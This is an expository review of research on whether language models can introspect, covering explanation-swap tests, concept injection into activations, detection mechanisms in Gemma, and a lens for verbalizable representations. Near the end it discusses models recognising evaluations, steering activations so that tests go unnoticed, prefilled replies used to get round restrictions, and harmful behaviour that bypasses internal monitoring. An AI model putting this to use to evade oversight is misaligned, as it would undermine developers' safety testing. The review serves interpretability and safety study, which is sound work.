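An explanation can score well without giving the cause of the answer. For example, a model may write that employees with short tenure tend to leave, because many articles in its training data say so. If its answers also follow those articles, the explanation will help predict them, even if the model wrote it without any information about how it reached this particular answer. In the same way, the outsiders in Nisbett and Bellows's study could match people's reports about their own judgments.

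Explanations could also help simply because any decent argument for an answer might make a reader expect the answer to stay the same. Without explanations, predictors tended to overestimate how often the model's answer would change. When it stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a different one 17–39% of the time, depending on the predictor. Explanations reduced this to 12–20%.

To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced a model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer, then repeated the predictions. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a new saleswoman would leave. GPT-5.2 stressed her short tenure, while Sonnet stressed her low pay and junior position given her age and degree. When the employee was changed to have a higher degree and longer tenure, GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, while Sonnet still predicted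 that she would leave. All five predictors correctly predicted each model's new answer when they read its own explanation, but not when they read the other model's.

The average effect was much smaller than this example suggests. For the top models in each family, NSG was between 30.2% and 35.9% with their own explanations and between 28.0% and 33.2% with another model's. The advantage ranged from 1.7 percentage points for Gemma 3 to 4.3 for GPT-5. Another model's explanation of its own answer therefore provided roughly nine tenths of the benefit. The remaining advantage is statistically reliable, and models' access to their own hidden reasoning can't fully explain it, because the Gemma 3 models don't produce any.

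Mayne and colleagues take the remainder as evidence of privileged access. Their comparison is too weak to support that conclusion because the outside explainer, unlike the observers in Morris and colleagues' study of human choices, had not studied the other model's record and was not trying to describe it. A comparable test would show an outsider hundreds of GPT-5.2's answers about employees and then ask it what those answers depend on.

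A model's explanations could also predict its answers better than an outsider's even if the model has no record of its earlier computation. The same weights produce the first answer, the explanation and the second answer. If those weights lead the model to treat tenure as more important than pay, it will emphasise tenure both when it forms a new opinion about why employees leave and when it makes its next prediction. The swap therefore shows that explanations carry some information specific to the model, but not that they are grounded in the computation they are supposed to describe.

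A low score also doesn't show that a description of a model's internal state is false. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for surprising behaviour in realistic conversations and edited the prompts to find its cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function that returns random numbers in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only one of 30. They then gave a predictor three tools that read a model's activations, and none improved its forecasts of what such edits would do. The tools' output usually included descriptions of both the feature that an edit would change and the behaviour, but almost never a statement that one caused the other.

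The score also depends on the predictor. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, had language models predict the outputs of text classifiers. The predictors mostly seemed to solve the classification task themselves, and explanations changed few of their predictions. Mayne and colleagues subtract how well a predictor does without the explanation, so this shortcut can't inflate their result, but it can hide useful information in the explanation. Their two strongest predictors gained about 5 percentage points from explanations, and the three weaker ones gained 11 or 12.

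### A reset button that resets nothing

Statements such as "I'm stuck" or "I feel more confident now" are harder to check than explanations of decisions, which imply something about the model's next decision. Szeider (2026) tested such statements in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* by changing the language around a task but not the task itself.

GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt for a new reason. Nobody told them that success was impossible. With each action, they had to describe their state and rate its unpleasantness from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). In half of the 80 main runs, they also had a tool described as a way to clear "accumulated state" when they noticed strain. The tool only returned a message that the system was back at baseline. In the other runs, the extra tool returned a message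 that all services were running normally.

After a model used the reset tool, its next rating was 1.17 points lower on average. The drop was 1.52 for Gemini, 1.48 for Opus, 1.38 for Grok and 0.38 for GPT-5.1, whose ratings were already low. After the status check, ratings fell by between zero (Opus) and 0.57 (Grok). The verbal descriptions of the models' states did not shift significantly.

Models may have used the reset tool when their ratings were unusually high, in which case some decline was likely anyway. The status tool is meant to control for this, but Opus and Gemini used it only about ten times each. In another version of the experiment, Szeider told models to rate only their progress on the task and to treat the tool's language as cosmetic. Gemini's and Grok's ratings still fell significantly. Opus stopped using the tool, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely to give a clear result.

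Szeider suggests that the models may have written whatever suited a story about relief, or that the tool's description may have changed their internal state, which they then reported correctly, like a patient who feels less pain after a sugar pill. His experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities, because it holds the task constant but not the activations, which change whenever the text does. In either case, a developer shouldn't take a falling distress rating as a sign of progress. The result doesn't contradict the finding that explanations of medical or employment predictions are informative, since those explanations can be right or wrong about the predictions.

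### Are these texts explanations at all?

In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue that existing tests of faithfulness do not suit self-explanations. Many of these tests remove the words that an explanation cites and check whether the answer changes. But a model may give different answers to an identical prompt, or change its answer because a comma is missing. It may also use general knowledge to reach the same answer without the important words.

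Varying answers are a problem for Mayne and colleagues too, because they collected only one answer per question in their main experiment. To measure the effect, they had two models answer the altered questions many times and calculated the score of an ideal predictor that always chose each model's most common answer. This predictor would score 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with actual scores of about 35% for both. Variation therefore accounts for about a third of Qwen's shortfall from a perfect score and a seventh of Gemma's. Three differently worded prompts gave similar scores for Qwen, between 26.3% and 29.9% on three datasets.

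These checks suggest that researchers can measure the problem and allow for it, at least where a model usually gives the same answer. They don't help when an explanation is about why the model's answers vary. In one car dilemma, GPT-5.2 wrote that it had picked an option arbitrarily. To find out whether this was true, the researchers would have had to ask it the same question repeatedly.

Herrewijnen and colleagues want researchers to also ask whether explanations help people make decisions, which they call actionability. They still require faithfulness, because they think nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. That requirement is too strict for one of their own proposals, in which a model lists the evidence for and against a diagnosis and the doctor decides. The doctor can check the evidence against the patient's file, regardless of why the model cited it. Faithfulness matters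 more when the doctor is deciding whether to trust the model with the next patient.

Drawing on Sarkar's *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024), they also doubt that models have any access to the process behind their answers. Sarkar points out that a model produces an explanation the same way it produces any other text. If it can't draw on the activations or weights that produced the answer, its explanation can't reflect them. He calls such texts "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they describe, though he thinks they can still prompt users to think critically. His example of the danger is that when New York lawyers asked ChatGPT whether the court cases it had invented were real, it said they were.

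When explanations are swapped between models, a model's own explanation predicts its behaviour slightly better than another model's does. This counts against the claim that a model's explanations of itself have no special standing. It doesn't refute Sarkar's claim about mechanism, since shared opinions could produce the same advantage. But his argument depends on a condition, and the design of these networks doesn't settle whether it holds. Attention can carry information from the positions where the model worked out its answer to the positions where it writes the explanation. Researchers can only show whether models use that information to describe themselves with a test of grounding, in which they alter the activations.

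## Can a model tell when its internal state has been altered?

When a model explains an ordinary answer, researchers usually don't know what a correct explanation would be. They can avoid this problem by altering the model's activations in a known way. If they add the pattern for "bread", the model is right if it reports a thought about bread and wrong if it reports nothing unusual.

The idea came partly from a public demonstration in 2024. Anthropic had turned up the components of Claude 3 Sonnet that respond to the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model then mentioned the bridge in almost every reply. Transformer's *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’* describes a user asking for an apple pie recipe without the bridge. The model got through a few steps, wrote that an orange bridge would come into view after 30 minutes of baking, and then added "Whoops, let me start over". Lindsey wanted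 to know whether a model could detect the internal disturbance before it showed in the text, where any reader could see it.

### Adding a concept to a running model

Lindsey tested this with concept injection. To get a pattern for bread, he gave the model the request "Tell me about bread" and recorded the activations at one layer just before the reply began. He did the same with many other words in place of "bread", averaged the results and subtracted the average. This removes whatever all such requests have in common and leaves a list of numbers, or vector, for bread:

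*v*<sub>bread</sub> = *a*<sub>bread</sub> − *a*<sub>baseline</sub>

In a new conversation, the user's message explains that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into the model's activations and will do so in half of the trials. It then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. From just before that question until the end of the reply, the software adds the vector to the activations *h* at the same layer:

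*h*′ = *h* + *α* × *v*<sub>bread</sub>

The strength, *α*, sets the size of the change. If an activation is 0.2 and the bread vector has 1.5 in the same position, a strength of 2 changes the activation to 3.2. In control trials, the software uses the same prompt but adds nothing, so a consistent difference in the answers must come from the injection.

Lindsey counted a reply as a success only if it was coherent, claimed an injection, named the right concept, and made the claim before the concept appeared in the text. One reply that failed the last requirement denied any injection, described a mental state like "my typical amphitheaters", and only then reported an injected thought about amphitheatres.

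In tests with 50 randomly chosen words, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. This was at the best injection strength and the best layer, roughly two thirds of the way through the network. The other seven Claude models did worse. None of the nine models claimed an injection in 100 control trials. In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". At high strengths, the model often just talked about the concept or produced garbled text.

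An injection might make a model answer yes to any question, so Lindsey also injected concepts before unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, and found no increase in yes answers. The model might also claim an injection only because doing so lets it talk about the concept, so he told Opus 4.1 to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing. It still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials. The explanation in the prompt seems to matter more. When he asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only two of the 50 replies suggested that the model had detected the concept.

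Even a successful reply contains many unverified claims. After an injection of "betrayal", Opus 4.1 wrote that it had something like an intrusive thought, which felt sudden and unconnected to the conversation. The experiment confirms that "betrayal" was injected, but the model may have invented the suddenness and the feeling. A prompt about injected thoughts encourages that kind of description. When Lindsey injected vectors with no known meaning, the model still sometimes named a concept, such as "mirror" or "Pennsylvania", with no apparent pattern.

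### Claiming a word it did not choose

The vectors come from activations recorded while a model reads about a concept, so a model might mistake an injection for text in its prompt. To test this, Lindsey injected a concept while the model read an unrelated sentence, then asked it either to say what word it was thinking about or to copy the sentence. All nine models did both tasks well above chance, so the injection had not overwritten the text. The result is weak evidence of self-monitoring because the injection may simply have supplied the word, as in Lindsey's "love" example.

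Lindsey's third experiment is closer to normal use, since some systems let users write the beginning of a model's reply, and people use this to get round its restrictions. He asked the model for the word that came to mind as it read a sentence, but filled in the answer himself with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When he then asked whether the model had meant to say that, it usually called the word an accident. If he also injected the vector for "bread" while the model was reading the sentence, Opus 4.1 more often said it had meant to say "bread", and made up a reason. Injecting an unrelated concept had less effect, and injecting "bread" after the filled-in answer did not produce the same change.

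The model's judgment of whether it meant a word therefore seems to depend partly on its activations before the word appeared. This is the most interesting of the four results because nobody had asked the model to examine those activations. It also shows that a self-report can depend on a model's earlier activations and still be false. The model had not chosen the word, and the reason it gave was invented, like the shoppers' praise for the stockings. The most effective layer was slightly past the middle of the network, earlier than in the first experiment, and Lindsey concludes that different kinds of introspection use different mechanisms.

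In the fourth experiment, Lindsey told each model to copy a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about something else, such as aquariums, and measured how closely its activations matched the aquarium vector. In all nine models, the match was closer after "think about" than after "don't think about", and in most it stayed above the baseline even after "don't think about". Promising a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as telling the model to do it. In Opus 4.1, the activation pattern for the word faded before the last layer and so had almost no effect on the output.

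Aoki and colleagues found much less control in their neurofeedback study, where models saw only a score. Lindsey's prompt includes the word "aquarium", so the model already has a pattern for it from reading the prompt and only has to keep that pattern active. He acknowledges that this may not require introspection.

### Detecting an injection without identifying it

Lindsey's success rate combines the ability to detect an injection with the ability to identify the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald scored these separately in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. They repeated Lindsey's first experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open-weight models, varying the layer and strength of the injection.

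| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Highest detection rate at any layer | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Highest identification rate at any layer | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| False alarms without injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Share of wrong guesses that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

The percentages leave out incoherent replies, which strong injections often caused. The control trials are also too few to show that false alarms never happen. A model with a 5% false alarm rate would still have about a one in five chance of giving none in 30 trials. In Qwen, detection was highest with injections at layer 30 and identification at layer 70, which suggests that the two work differently.

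Lederman and Mahowald argue that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is, then guess. Qwen guessed "apple" in 3,542 of its 4,733 wrong answers. This looks like a default, because Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97% when asked to name a word with no injection. Llama gives "apple" a probability of only 0.01% for the same request, yet "apple" was also its most common wrong guess, and nobody has explained why. The models' other wrong guesses tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts.

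Lederman and Mahowald reason that if detection used the content of the injection, wrong guesses should be related to the right answer. For example, a model injected with "lightning" might guess "weather". Their grading weakens this argument. They told the judge model to be very lenient and to accept related words as correct, so it would have counted most near misses as successes. But there were few successes even under this lenient grading, which supports their view.

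Lederman and Mahowald also tried to change one ability, detection or identification, without changing the other. The model normally replies "Ok" to the explanation of the experiment before it is asked about injection. They replaced this reply with the name of the concept, such as "Bread". Neither model gave a false alarm when there was no injection. When there was one, the extra word helped identification more than detection at every layer. Qwen's largest gains were from 6.1% to 23.8% in identification and from 22.7% to 34.1% in detection. The gain in identification is unsurprising, since the word was in the transcript, but it shows that a correct name isn't proof that a model has read its own activations.

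Another experiment stopped the injection at the end of the prompt. Qwen still detected it nearly as often. But with injections at layer 50 or later, its replies mentioned the concept much less often, so many of the correct answers in the original experiment probably depended on the injection pushing the model towards the word while it wrote. With injections between layers 20 and 40, stopping made no significant difference to how often the replies mentioned the concept, so continued pushing can't account for every correct answer.

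The timing also fits Lederman and Mahowald's account. Qwen often answered yes in its first word. Wrong guesses came after about 12 words on average, while correct ones came after about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and about 43 for injections at layer 35. They suggest that the model says "apple" early unless the injection has had time to shift it away from this default guess.

### Yes to hands, yes to a cow

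Lederman and Mahowald, like Lindsey, found that injection rarely changes the answer to plain questions, such as whether most spiders have six legs. They then tried false claims presented in the same way as the real experiment. They told Qwen that in half of the trials they would give it the sensation of having hands, and asked whether it had hands it could feel. At one of the settings where detection seemed most genuine, Qwen said yes 29% of the time under injection. At the same setting, it said yes 16.3% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow.

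At these settings, the model answered yes to the real question more often than to the false ones, and Lederman and Mahowald conclude that part of the effect is genuine. The size of that part is uncertain. An injection evidently makes the model more likely to accept strange claims when the prompt has led up to them, and some of the 53.9% must come from this.

In their most revealing control, Qwen read a transcript in which a researcher asked another model about injected thoughts, and had to say whether that model had received one. The transcript contained no evidence either way. But when the researchers injected concepts into Qwen, at many layers it said yes about the other model as often as about itself.

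At some early layers, Qwen answered yes about itself much more often than about another model. In an earlier version of their paper, Lederman and Mahowald took this gap as evidence that the model had direct access to its own state. They have since lost confidence in that reading, because the prompt about the other model was much longer, and equally long prompts about Qwen itself reduced the number of yeses in the same way. With a short prompt about a second system named Chat, Qwen answered yes about the other system far more often than with the long prompt, though often still less than about itself. The remaining gap is smaller and depends on an unusual prompt.

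### Information about the concept

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found more information about content in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They injected a concept only while the model processed the first exchange of a conversation, whose wording they had fixed in advance, and removed it before asking about it. The model could therefore detect the injection only through the intermediate results it had stored for those earlier words. They measured the probability that the model's next word would be "yes" instead of sampling replies. This probability can reveal shifts too small to change most answers.

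At first, the probability of "yes" was almost the same without an injection (0.2%) as with one (0.3%). The researchers then added a document to the prompt with an explanation of how a network's earlier activations remain available to its later processing, an emphatic claim that models can introspect, and the quoted summary of Lindsey's paper. The probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% with an injection but only to 0.8% without one. A document that simply made the model more agreeable would have raised both figures substantially.

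The document may have made the model less likely to deny an injection it had already detected internally. To check, the researchers used the logit lens, which converts the activations at an intermediate layer into next-word probabilities as if that layer were the last. After an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layer 60 of 64, then fell sharply in the final two or three layers. Lederman and Mahowald saw a similar rise and fall in their larger models, even in trials where the model denied any injection. Training on human feedback may have taught models to deny unusual abilities, but Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did not test this.

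The argument in the document can't be the whole explanation. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked more vaguely whether some concept seemed salient, the most helpful addition was meaningless filler text, which brought accuracy to 84%. In Llama 3.3 70B, the document about introspection lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, which is worse than guessing. Injection also shifted the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 percentage points on some questions unrelated to introspection that the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids.

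To test for content, the researchers injected one of nine concepts and had the model choose from a numbered list, which they reshuffled between trials. They measured the mutual information between the injected concept *c* and the chosen one *g*:

*I* = Σ *p*(*c*, *g*) log<sub>2</sub> [*p*(*c*, *g*) ÷ (*p*(*c*) *p*(*g*))]

The result can range from 0 bits, if the choice is unrelated to the injection, to log<sub>2</sub> 9, or about 3.17 bits, if the choice always reveals the concept. The document raised the figure from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. At 0.61 bits, someone guessing the injected concept from the choice is as uncertain as if there were about six equally likely concepts, and at 1.05 bits, just over four. The best of the 24 combinations of question and document reached 1.66 bits. Even then, the model identified "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89%, but never "cats" or "bread". These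 choices also come from the logit lens, at a layer where the information is stronger than in the final output.

This shows that information about the concept persists after the injection stops. Lederman and Mahowald object that it doesn't show that the model recognises the concept as injected, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept the objection. If traces of "love" remain in the stored results, the word may stand out when the model reaches it in the list, leading the model to choose its number without having registered anything about its own state. The shuffled list does rule out the simplest explanation, a tendency to say the word "love".

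The two results are therefore compatible. Picking a concept from a list of nine is also easier than naming one from scratch. The remaining disagreement is over whether detection uses the information about content. In Qwen-32B, prompts that improved detection tended to improve identification too (correlation 0.68), which suggests a shared mechanism. But the correlation was weak and not significant in two larger models, and in Qwen-32B, information about content was highest under a prompt where detection was at chance.

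Pearson-Vogel and colleagues summarise a more direct test by Singh and colleagues. In that test, models that seemed to detect injections couldn't reliably tell a change to their activations from a matching change to their input. A model that recognised a thought as injected should be able to tell them apart, so the result favours the explanation that models have only a general sense that something is unusual.

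### Eight models at chance

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found that eight open-weight models with between 0.5 and 15 billion parameters did not detect changes to their activations. He altered the activations while each model worked on ordinary test questions, for example by scaling them up or replacing them, and asked the model whether its computation had changed. He asked the same question in matched trials where he had altered nothing. The largest set of trials covered two models and 11,216 matched pairs. Given one altered and one unaltered trial from this set, using the models' answers to pick out the altered one would succeed 50.07% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

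Testing whether a model can detect changes to its internal state requires a comparison with unaltered trials. In one set of tests, Mistral 7B reported a change in 94.9% of altered trials, but also in 89.5% of unaltered ones. Qwen2.5-7B always reported no change.

The alterations left clear traces in the models' activations. A probe at the altered layer detected whether an alteration had occurred with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen and 75% in Mistral, and at later layers it made no errors on 48 test examples. Qwen always denied a change, but it reported lower confidence in its denials after an alteration, averaging 0.62 compared with 0.86 without one.

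Ferrara concludes that current open-weight models can't introspect on this kind of alteration. His evidence supports this only for the models and prompts he tested. Lederman and Mahowald used models many times larger, and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen rarely reported injections until the prompt changed. Most of Ferrara's alterations also had no meaning that a model could put into words, so he could not test whether models can identify them. A probe trained to detect alterations may pick up a difference that the network itself doesn't use.

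### From artificial disturbances to ordinary reasoning

High detection rates are not much of a reason to trust a model's explanations of its reasoning. An injected vector is foreign to the computation it disturbs, so a model could detect it with a general mechanism for noticing foreign patterns. That mechanism would have found nothing when Claude added 36 and 59, because every step was part of the normal computation. To explain the sum correctly, Claude would have needed to report what its activations represented, such as an estimate near 92 and a last digit of 5. This is closer to identifying an injected concept than to detecting an injection, and models were worse at identification in every experiment that scored both.

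A model that fails to report an injected vector might still be able to report states that arise in the usual way, because nothing in its normal training resembles such a vector. Lindsey acknowledges that he doesn't know how his results carry over to natural conditions. His experiment with the filled-in word gives the best reason to think they do to some extent, because models disown such words without any injection. He used injection only to find out what they rely on when they do so.

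*When AI models begin to notice their own thoughts*, Brodsky's article for IBM, quotes two of the company's researchers on what this ability might be for. David Cox is not entirely surprised that a model can monitor its own processing to some degree, if that makes it better at the tasks developers train it for, and he warns against philosophising too much about it. Karthikeyan Natesan Ramamurthy hopes that a model could recognise a bad thought in time for developers to stop it. However, these experiments test only whether a model recognises a foreign thought, and a harmful plan that it forms in the normal way may not seem foreign.

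Whether models can detect changes to their internal state matters for safety testing. Models increasingly recognise when developers are testing them, and some researchers have proposed altering their activations during safety tests to keep them from noticing. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues warn that developers shouldn't assume a model won't detect the alteration, even if it denies doing so when asked.

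## What inside a model lets it report on itself?

There is a good argument for expecting a language model to have no ability to inspect itself. In its first stage of training, the model learns to predict text that people wrote. Suppose the text is a forum post in which someone describes what goes through her mind when she pictures a beach. To predict her next word, the model needs to know what people like her tend to write. The "I" in the post refers to her, and the model's own activations are not evidence about her mind. This stage of training therefore rewards the model for imitating introspective writing without rewarding introspection itself.

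Later training doesn't obviously change this. Rewarding replies that users like makes information about users useful to a model. Rewarding correct proofs or working code makes it useful to notice that an approach has failed, but a model can do that by rereading what it has written. On this view, a model's talk about its inner states is imitation, and a model that answers "yes" after an injection does so only because the injection disrupted its processing.

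This argument makes self-inspection unlikely, but it can't show that a network has no mechanism for it. Researchers can look for one.

### How Gemma detects an injection

Macar and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the mechanism in Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model. They injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62, following the procedure Lindsey had used on Claude. The model reported an injection in about 39% of these trials and in none of the trials without one. To find out why, they broke the output of the later multi-layer perceptrons into interpretable features, much as Lindsey and colleagues did to trace addition.

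They found two groups of features. Gate features, in layers 45 to 61, are active when there is no injection and push the model towards answering "No". Many of them are also active around negative answers to other questions, so "No" seems to be a general default. Evidence carriers are most common at layer 38, just after the injection. Each one becomes more active as the activations move further in a particular direction, and together the hundreds of thousands of carriers can respond to many kinds of disturbance. Some are specific to a subject, such as a feature for geological terms that responds to "granite", while others are linked to interjections and changes of topic. Active carriers suppress the gates, which weakens the push towards "No" and lets the model answer "Yes".

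The strongest gate becomes less active whether the researchers add a concept's vector or subtract it. A single feature can't produce this pattern because it responds to movement in only one direction, but many carriers that respond to different directions can produce it by suppressing the same gate.

To test whether the gates cause the answer, Macar and colleagues injected concepts but held the gates at the values they have without an injection. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. They also copied the gates' values from injected trials into trials without an injection, and the model then reported an injected thought up to 25.1% of the time. The 200 features that push hardest towards "Yes" had no such effect. Injecting a concept apparently leads the model to answer "Yes" by removing what would otherwise make it answer "No".

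The evidence for the carriers, the first step of the circuit, is weaker than the evidence for the last step. Disabling all the carriers that feed the strongest gate roughly doubled its activity during an injection, so they do suppress it. But disabling the top-ranked carriers reduced detection only modestly. Macar and colleagues think this is because many features each contribute a little, which is plausible.

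### Is it only a push towards "yes"?

A sceptic could reply that some concept vectors happen to point in a direction that makes the model agree with anything. To test this, Macar and colleagues compared 242 concepts that the model detected in at least 32% of trials with 258 that it detected less often. The difference between the average vectors of the two groups gives a direction *d*, scaled to length 1. Any concept vector *v* can then be split into a part along *d* and a remainder *r*:

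*v* = (*v* · *d*) *d* + *r*

One direction does not fully explain how well a concept is detected. Giving well-detected concepts the *d* part of poorly detected ones reduced detection from 66.1% to 39.0%, still well above the 8.8% for poorly detected concepts. Exchanging the remainders instead, which would have no effect if *d* explained everything, reduced detection to 44.4%. For poorly detected concepts, the same exchanges raised detection to 34.2% and 32.8%, respectively.

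In another test, the researchers subtracted one concept's vector from another's, then injected the difference and, separately, its negative. If a single direction produced the "Yes", at most one of the two injections could trigger it, but both did for 23.3% of pairs of well-detected concepts. Gemma still detected injections when the prompt penalised any mention of one, so, like Claude, it wasn't claiming them just to discuss the concept.

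These results rule out a single "say yes" direction as the whole explanation, although *d* alone accounts for 31% of the variation in detection between concepts. A more complicated push towards agreement could still be involved. If the gates support "No" as an answer to many questions, suppressing them could also make the model accept other unlikely claims. That would fit Lederman and Mahowald's finding that Qwen, under injection, sometimes agreed that it had hands.

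The gates matter much less for naming the concept. To study naming separately, Macar and colleagues began the model's reply with a claim that it had detected a thought, then let the model name the concept. Holding the gates at their normal values reduced correct answers only from 57.7% to 46.2%. As in Qwen, the best injection point for detection was earlier than the best one for naming. Separate mechanisms for detection and naming would explain how a model can correctly report an injection and then wrongly guess "apple".

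### Where detection comes from

Results from the base version of Gemma support the sceptic. It reported an injection in 42.3% of trials without one and about 40% of trials with one, so its answers carried no information about its state. The strongest gate also responded much less to injections than it did in the finished assistant.

To find out which part of post-training makes the difference, Macar and colleagues tested OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers have released copies from each stage. The first stage, supervised fine-tuning, trains a model to imitate example assistant replies token by token, as it earlier imitated general text. The next stage, preference training, uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, one marked as better, and raises the probability of the better reply relative to the worse one. OLMo's version, direct preference optimization, measures these changes against a frozen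 copy of the model.

After supervised fine-tuning, OLMo claimed injections more often when there were none. After preference training, false alarms almost disappeared and some detection remained. The researchers then took the copy from the fine-tuning stage and trained it further on 5,000 pairs of replies, in several ways:

| Further training | Detection rate minus false alarm rate |
|---|---|
| Preference training | +14.4 points |
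| Preference training without the frozen copy | +12.8 points |
| Preference training with the preferences shuffled | +0.6 points |
| Imitating only the better replies | −13.5 points |
| Preference training with the preferences reversed | −21.8 points |

The contrast between better and worse replies matters much more than their subject, since the ability survived when the researchers left out any one subject area. The sceptic is therefore right that imitation didn't produce detection in these models, but wrong to assume that later training couldn't produce it unless it was designed to. However, OLMo both detected and named only 7% of injected concepts after the standard preference training in the table, so the effect is small. Macar and colleagues don't know how preference training produces the mechanism.

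Post-training also seems to suppress some of the ability it creates. It teaches models to refuse certain requests, and Macar and colleagues suspect that it also teaches them to deny having thoughts. When the researchers removed Gemma's tendency to refuse, its detection of fairly weak injections rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. The share of injections it both detected and named rose from 4.6% to 24.1%. The gates still responded to injections as usual, so the tendency to refuse appears to be a separate obstacle.

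Even a 7.3% false alarm rate would be a serious problem if injections were rare. If half of all conversations contained an injection, about 90% of the model's claims to have detected one would be correct. If only one conversation in 100 contained one, about 92% would be false.

### Finding what a model can put into words

To explain an ordinary answer, a model needs more than a way to detect disturbances. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic looked for the parts of a model's activations that the model can put into words. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

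Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the activations *h* at layer *ℓ* and position *t* would affect the last layer's activations at that position and every later position *t*′. They average this effect over positions in 1,000 texts:

*J*<sub>*ℓ*</sub> = average of ∂*h*<sub>final, *t*′</sub> ÷ ∂*h*<sub>*ℓ*, *t*</sub>

The result is a grid of numbers that translates activations at layer *ℓ* into their typical effect on the last layer. The researchers then apply the model's conversion from last-layer activations to a score for every token, which gives each token a direction at layer *ℓ*. Moving the activations in the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average, to write "spider" now or later. Averaging over many texts separates content the model can generally put into words from content that affects its wording only in one context. The logit lens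 skips the translation between layers, so it works less well in earlier layers.

In the middle layers, about 25 of these word directions are typically active at once, and they account for less than 10% of the variation in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues compare the directions to the global workspace that some neuroscientists propose for the human brain. This workspace would be a small shared store whose contents many separate processes can use and a person can report. The researchers take no position on whether models have experiences.

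In one experiment, researchers told the model to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "soccer" just before the answer. When the researchers replaced the part of the activations that pointed towards "soccer" with an equal amount pointing towards "rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

This result alone isn't surprising, because the lens selects directions for their effect on words. The researchers therefore derived a pattern for each concept using a different method, the one Lindsey used for the bread vector. They split each pattern into a part made up of word directions, which held only 6–7% of the pattern's variance, and a remainder. Swapping the first part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% when they swapped the remainder at the same strength. A model can therefore contain a lot of information about a concept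 in a form that has little effect on what it reports.

### Computation outside the workspace

The same word directions also carry intermediate results. When the model had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a similar hidden step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time.

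The model hardly used these directions for other tasks. Gurnee and colleagues gave it a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the workspace. When asked what language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" had been just as visible to the lens in that task, so a concept can be present in the workspace without affecting what the model does.

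In a test with lines of similar length, the model broke its own lines in about the right place, although the lens showed no numbers. When asked how long a line was, it answered 46, and this time the lens did show numbers. Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed the answer to 65 but didn't change where the model broke its lines. The model evidently had the line length available for both tasks, but its report relied on a version of that information that it didn't use to break lines. A correct report therefore doesn't show that the reported information guided the behaviour.

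The researchers also removed the ten strongest word directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to write. In the heaviest version, accuracy fell almost to zero on questions with a hidden step but barely changed on multiple-choice questions and judgments of sentiment. Accuracy on mathematical word problems fell less when the model wrote out its steps, probably because the text then held intermediate results that the workspace would otherwise have carried. Gurnee and colleagues can't yet predict which tasks will use the workspace, and they warn that a well-practised harmful behaviour might bypass it.

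### What remains of the sceptic's argument

The workspace suggests why access to its own states might help a network even when it is predicting other people's text. To predict the number of legs, the network has to compute "spider" and make that result available to a later step. A shared format for such results is useful for prediction, and a word-like format is convenient because the network outputs only words. Self-reports can then draw on contents that developed for prediction. Gurnee and colleagues found the workspace in a base model too, which fits this account, but Macar and colleagues found that reliable detection of injections came only with post-training.

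Sceptics have a stronger case about reports of feelings. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed part of the workspace while models described their own streams of consciousness, the models used much less language about experience and sounded more mechanical. The same happened when the models described how a person might feel on opening an unexpected letter. The workspace therefore supports this language whether the subject is the model or an imagined person, so the result is not evidence that the model has the feelings it describes.

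Reports on reasoning fall in between. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers. An explanation that the model reached 21, doubled it and added 7 would match those intermediate results. But the lens doesn't show how the model added 4 and 17. The model may have used a routine outside the workspace, which could also be why Claude described carrying the 1 when it added 36 and 59. The lens also lists single tokens without showing how they are related. It can show that "spider", "legs" and "eight" are present, but an explanation has to state how one led to another.

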